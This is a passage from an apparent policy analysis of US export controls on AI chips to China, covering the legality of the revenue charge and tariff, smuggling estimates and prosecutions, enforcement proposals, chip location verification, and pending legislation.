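The new design gives the government a stronger defense on fees. BIS charges nothing for the license, and customs officers instead collect the money under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Dong replies that this only changes where the government collects the fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) considers the question open. The words "in connection with" could cover a charge under another statute, but no court appears to have interpreted them. In the government's favor, the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to chips made there and sold to China.

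The tariff also raises a problem under Section 232, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this includes charging duties. But this tariff rests on an official finding that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, and the proclamation exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. The H200s bound for China enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service remarks that the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Supporters can answer that the tariff encourages companies to make their export chips in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude on tariffs.

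The government's constitutional case is weaker than before. The H200s are physical goods that now leave from American soil, so neither of the defenses Harrell suggested applies. The government can still argue that it taxes the import, not the export. Dong counters with a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for export cargo because the insurance was an integral part of exporting. A compulsory stop for testing is at least as closely tied to the export. The Court does allow charges that pay for a government service, but a tariff set as a percentage of the chips' value doesn't look like one.

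### Who could sue

Dong is much more optimistic than Harrell about standing to sue. Trump's remarks suggest that he would not have allowed the licenses without the payments, so Dong thinks anyone harmed by the licenses can trace that harm to an illegal condition. The parties she lists include rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers, and customers who face longer waits for chips.

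This argument is weakest for the H20, because the administration said in July that it would license the chip, before anyone reported a payment. It is stronger for the H200, because Trump announced the permission and the charge together. Dong also suggests that states such as California could sue, because the charge reduces Nvidia's taxable income. But if the administration would not have granted licenses without the charge, those states gained from the deal. Their case works only if the sales would have gone ahead anyway, which is the opposite of what the rival companies need to show.

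The Congressional Research Service's view is closer to Harrell's. It adds that a chipmaker that won its case might lose its licenses, since the government could refuse them. It also describes a lawsuit that two Nvidia shareholders filed against the company in Delaware in January 2026. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reported that they asked for company records. They did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. As of early December 2026, no court is reported to have ruled on whether the payments are legal.

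### Whether sales hold back China's chip industry

The case for selling is partly about software. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that Huawei's chips use a different software platform from Nvidia's. Switching between them causes costly delays, so developers who leave Nvidia may never come back. ITIF therefore supports the sales but opposes taking a cut of the revenue. Sales to China also take customers away from Huawei. The Biden administration accepted part of this reasoning, according to Winter-Levy. It banned the strongest chips but left weaker ones on sale, partly to give Chinese companies less reason to develop their own.

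Critics reply that China needs no further encouragement to build its own chip supply chain. Winter-Levy said China already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the effort and assigns its best people to it. Egan pointed to critical minerals, where state support made China dominant. Both thought selling chips would relieve China's main shortage. Winter-Levy said China has the talent, energy and capital for AI, but that nearly all of its AI companies name advanced chips as their main constraint.

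Egan also rejected the idea that the H20 was merely an old chip. China could not make an equivalent because it could neither import nor make the high-bandwidth memory. That memory makes the chip well suited to inference, which developers can also use to produce training data, so the H20 can help China train better models even though it is mediocre for training itself.

She also worried that the Netherlands and Japan might stop cooperating on restrictions on chipmaking machines if they concluded that American policy was for sale. The United States had asked both countries to give up sales of the machines for the sake of security, and it was now taking a share of American chip sales to China. The machines matter more to China's chip industry than any shipment of H20s.

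Rozenshtein asked whether DeepSeek had already shown that the controls didn't work. Egan answered that DeepSeek had generally trained on Nvidia chips that it bought before the controls took full effect or obtained through smugglers. She mentioned the H100 rather than the H800 described in reports on V3, but Nvidia makes both, so DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that Chinese chips are good enough. Egan had also seen reports that DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips and ran into serious problems.

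A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but that speeds up China's chip industry only if Huawei can make more chips. China's dependence on foreign machines, which Rasser and Wolf stressed in 2022, limits production. In August 2025, Winter-Levy cited the administration's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year. Forecasts for 2026 also suggest that supply is the limit. CNAS reports two, one of 300,000 chips and the other of 700,000, and the lower one assumes that China will run short of high-bandwidth memory.

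Huawei's output is growing from a low base, and in the near term a shortage of parts seems to limit it more than a shortage of buyers. If so, selling Nvidia chips to China will do little to reduce Huawei's production this year or next. The argument for sales is stronger over a longer period, in which Huawei could reinvest its revenue and developers could get used to its software.

### What China could buy, and what it received

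CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s and that American users had bought 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million. The cap is half of that, or 850,000, plus the equivalent of about 40,000 more from AMD's chip. American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the cap will hardly grow.

| Quantity | H200s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Cap on sales to China, H200 and MI325X only | 890,000 |
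| Cap if BIS licensed every eligible chip | 2.3 million |
| China's expected production in 2026 | 390,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | possibly under 200,000 |

The first three figures are CNAS estimates from January 2026, and the last two come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). CNAS estimated that 890,000 H200s would nearly match all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It also doubted that exporters could honestly certify that American customers would not lose out, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need the same scarce factory capacity.

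Beijing did more than Washington to limit the sales. Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked the H200 in January, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 of the chips each.

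Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Interim chief executive Colette Kress announced on November 17 that the company had since stopped shipping them, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Those sales can't include all 600,000 chips said to be in Hong Kong, since that would put the price at $4,000 each, which is implausibly low. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

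Beijing's conduct supports Winter-Levy's claim that it is committed to self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. It also weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent, because the Chinese government can refuse the chips. But Chinese companies still want them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow.

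Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to save their H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference. This suggests Beijing now considers domestic chips adequate for much of the work that Egan thought the H20 would do, but still needs Nvidia chips for training.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may settle part of the dispute. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. According to Mayer Brown, the original bill would have required the administration to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China and several other countries, much as it does for arms sales. Senator Jim Banks got a version into the Senate's annual defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

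The current version goes further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access to chips in overseas data centers. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defense bill, along with bills on tracking chips and on chipmaking machines. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

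The ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. The administration could still license it case by case and collect the 25 percent, unless Congress used its 30 days to object.

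## Smuggling and enforcement

The US government bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China, yet by mid-2025 they were the most sought-after AI chips on the unofficial market there. Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence that buyers were diverting its chips to China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

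### How many chips reach China

The first detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling came from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS had several reasons to think smuggling was happening on a large scale. China has a long record of getting around US technology controls, and its AI developers have a strong motive, since only two of 22 notable Chinese models with known hardware had been trained on Chinese chips. Six news outlets had independently found evidence of big shipments, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

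CNAS then simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each order to China. The simulation repeatedly drew random values for the unknowns, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. Its estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

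*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extends the count through 2025. It puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

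| Epoch AI's estimate through 2025, in H100-equivalents | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| From cases of diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From the resale market in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For the first row, Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. The last step matters most, and for it Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, a guess it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 had really been smuggled, the total would be about 350,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2.8 million at 10 percent.

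The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. Such extremes are unlikely in the simulation, but the range of its estimates is still wide.

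Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the 282,000 chips, and neither has gone to trial. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 chips is close to CNAS's, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, like differences in how countries classify goods. But smuggling could also explain the gap, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have more reason to hide them from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

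### Prosecutions and penalties

The largest indictment concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group allegedly set up dummy servers to fool auditors and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them. In the indictment, prosecutors trace $510 million of the servers to China and allege that most of the others went there too.

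One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027. The third defendant had not appeared in court by October. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

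Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 are unaccounted for, but that doesn't prove they went to China. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to look inside some boxes. He said he had honestly believed his earlier denials that chips were being diverted.

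EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

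Other cases are smaller. Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) describes a sham real-estate company in Florida that prosecutors say helped ship 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three other men of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in 2023 and inventing buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order also failed. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had dismantled another network, in an operation that Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) identifies as Operation Gatekeeper. In the fall of 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

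The biggest penalties, however, were for transfers of chipmaking machines and chip-design technology, not AI chips. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for using a South Korean subsidiary to send China $126 million of chipmaking machines. Cadence Design Systems had accepted penalties of $95 million the previous July, after its employees transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university. Together these make up more than 80 percent of the nearly $420 million in semiconductor penalties and forfeitures that Gerut counts for the year to May 2026. Fines do less to deter chip smugglers, because a shell company that exists for a few months, unlike a large, established company, probably can't pay such amounts.

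### Chung's plan to put intelligence officers in BIS

The men accused over the 750 servers placed their order in 2023 and faced charges more than two years later. Christian Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer and a doctoral candidate at Princeton, criticizes this kind of enforcement in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*. He says BIS mostly investigates and punishes violations after the fact, using intelligence that reaches it piecemeal in emails, briefing books and calls. He wants the government to monitor buyers continuously, verify who they are and prevent bad sales.

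Chung would start with about ten people on loan to BIS from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Treasury's financial intelligence office. They would map smuggling routes, expose shell companies and follow suspicious payments, and BIS would use their findings in its daily licensing work. The agencies could arrange this among themselves without a new law or budget. BIS is short of secure offices and classified computers, so the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend some until Congress pays for permanent ones.

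The team could work in the existing Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which Chung says now does little more than keep agencies from interfering with one another's cases. Chung would give it staff to pick targets, vet buyers and analyze intelligence together with the Commerce Department's AI standards center. The coordination center would also declassify some findings, such as the naming patterns of shell companies, so exporters know what to look for.

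BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it can't confirm. Exporters must get a statement from a listed buyer about how it will use the goods, but a front company can easily lie. Chung wants BIS to use the list much more freely and keep adding companies that intelligence connects to the Chinese government.

A related measure, the "50% rule", automatically extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. Without it, a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS adopted the rule at the end of September 2025, days after Chung's article appeared. In November it suspended the rule, initially for a year, as part of a trade truce with China.

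Chung blames such delays on the Commerce Department's dual task of promoting American exports and restricting some of them. Chung argues that better intelligence would ease this conflict because BIS could restrict only companies with demonstrable ties to the Chinese military or security services and leave other trade alone. Officials who worry about lost sales may find this persuasive, but better intelligence would not have saved the 50% rule, which Washington gave up in a bargain with Beijing.

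Another obstacle is the ban on spying to help American companies compete. Chung thinks the ban makes intelligence agencies too cautious about chip smuggling, and asks policymakers to say clearly which work is allowed. Intelligence officers already work with law enforcement to curb the spread of weapons, under congressional oversight.

Companies may also fear that spy agencies will see the business secrets they share with BIS. Chung would keep companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work, let inspectors general check for misuse and have the analysts focus on foreign networks. Keeping the reports separate has a drawback that Chung doesn't discuss, because companies' own records can be among the best leads. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites, for example, revealed the gap of 50,000 processors.

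Commerce had concerns about Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. Ten analysts might have strengthened the evidence, but an official would still have had to act on it.

CNAS proposed a similar joint team three months before Chung did, along with rewards for whistleblowers. The model for the rewards is a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has helped the government collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards seem well suited to schemes like the one at Super Micro, which allegedly involved several insiders and brokers.

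Chung also wants to share more intelligence with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Governments that fear economic or political retaliation may share privately what they would not say in public. Some Asian governments already bring their own cases. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports on a Taiwanese prosecution.

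### Whether looser rules need more enforcement

Soon after Washington agreed to license the H20, Chung argued that looser sales rules make enforcement more important. BIS has to make sure that licensed chips reach only approved buyers, that those buyers don't help the Chinese military and that nobody slips a stronger chip into the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* agrees that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor. The H200 rule of January 2026 supports this point, because it requires BIS to check a sales cap, laboratory tests and several promises from the exporter.

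Looser export rules may reduce smuggling, though they can also give BIS more licenses to monitor. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was off the market. Epoch AI notes that demand on the unofficial market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restriction. The effect is probably limited, because many buyers wanted Blackwell chips and the H20 is a poor substitute.

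### Checking a chip's location

Both CNAS and Chung favor technology that shows where a chip is. Janet Egan explained the simplest version on *Scaling Laws*, the podcast episode by Rozenshtein and colleagues. A chip exchanges a signal with a trusted server nearby, and the time this takes is used to calculate the maximum distance between them.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so every millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

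maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

A slow reply proves much less, because delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. A chip that replies after 30 milliseconds could be 3,000 kilometers away in southern China or next door on a congested network. A slow or missing reply is therefore a reason to inspect a data center, not proof of smuggling. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to reply in its place. The key is stored inside the processor, so a smuggler can't move it to a dummy server with a hair dryer, as they can with a serial number label.

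Egan said this was already possible, reportedly without major changes to the chips. It is of little use for chips that Washington has agreed to sell to China. It is most useful in countries such as Malaysia, where BIS could use it to identify smuggling routes.

Remote shutdown is a separate idea that Egan thought needed much more research. A "kill switch" creates a way into the chip that attackers might find. Engineers would also have to make it tamperproof and reliable. Location checks only report where a chip is, so a failure does less damage.

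### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, which could include regular location checks. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond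 to requests for comment.

Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster's argument. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate its chips. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. CSIS raises a separate concern about whether foreign customers will keep trusting American technology with such controls built in.

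The larger weakness of the chip-tracking bill may be that it would not strictly require location signals. The version Newsroom America describes would also accept facility inspections or a company's own attestations. The Super Micro defendants allegedly got past inspections with dummy servers, and a front company would sign a false attestation. The bill's effectiveness would depend largely on which method the Commerce Department chose to require. The bill is not yet law, but congressional leaders plan to attach it to the annual defense bill along with the AI OVERWATCH Act.

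### BIS's budget and Chinese companies abroad

BIS staff would have to follow up the alerts from any tracking system. The agency's total budget was $191 million as of June 2025, according to CNAS, and the White House requested $313 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress added $44 million, about a third of the requested increase. For 2027, the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export control workforce, according to Gerut. An opinion article in CyberScoop says the federal government spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

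BIS also has to find out who owns the buyers, because its 2023 license requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies abroad. In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) was still urging Congress to limit Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever they operate. In a clarification issued on May 31, BIS confirmed that the requirement covers chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X.

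Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips abroad without licenses before the guidance, and that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed this. Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. If the lawyers are right, anyone who made such sales without a license broke the rules, and BIS could still pursue them. BIS can fine sellers even if they did not know who the buyer's parent company was. A criminal conviction requires proof that the seller broke the rules willfully, which is harder to show when a shell company hides the real owner.
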